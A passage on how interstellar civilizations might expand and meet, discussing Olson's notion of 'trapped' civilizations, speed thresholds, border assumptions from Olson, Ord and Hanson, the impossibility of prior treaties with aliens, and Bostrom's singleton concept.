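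Better engines can leave a latecomer with less territory, because everyone else has them too. Olson calls a civilization "trapped" if it meets a border in every direction before it has expanded as far as it otherwise could. A civilization with two neighbours 3 billion light-years away, at right angles in the sky, is trapped at speeds above about 0.76c. If the neighbours are on opposite sides of the sky, his formula puts the threshold at only 0.29c. He assumes that nobody fights and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, so the borders last.

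Olson and Ord (2021) similarly assume, in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, that expansion stops only at another civilization's territory or when cosmic acceleration isolates the settlers. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after civilizations meet. Neighbours might keep peaceful borders or fight over them. If war is possible, the number of powers would again depend on whether defence has the advantage over attack, this time between civilizations that might each own millions of galaxies.

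Rivals from Earth can bargain before they leave, but species from different galaxies cannot, and a treaty signed in the Solar System would not bind a civilization that nobody there had met. Stone adds that an enforcer would have to dominate aliens with whom it shared no history, or negotiate with aliens whose minds and values might be entirely different from its own. Delay would make this harder, because news of a meeting 500 million light-years from Earth would take more than 500 million years to reach home. Colonists at the frontier would have to choose between war and peace themselves.

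A human singleton that met such a neighbour would stop being a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even if it had lost no stars and faced no rebellion, because it could not overrule an independent power within its reach.
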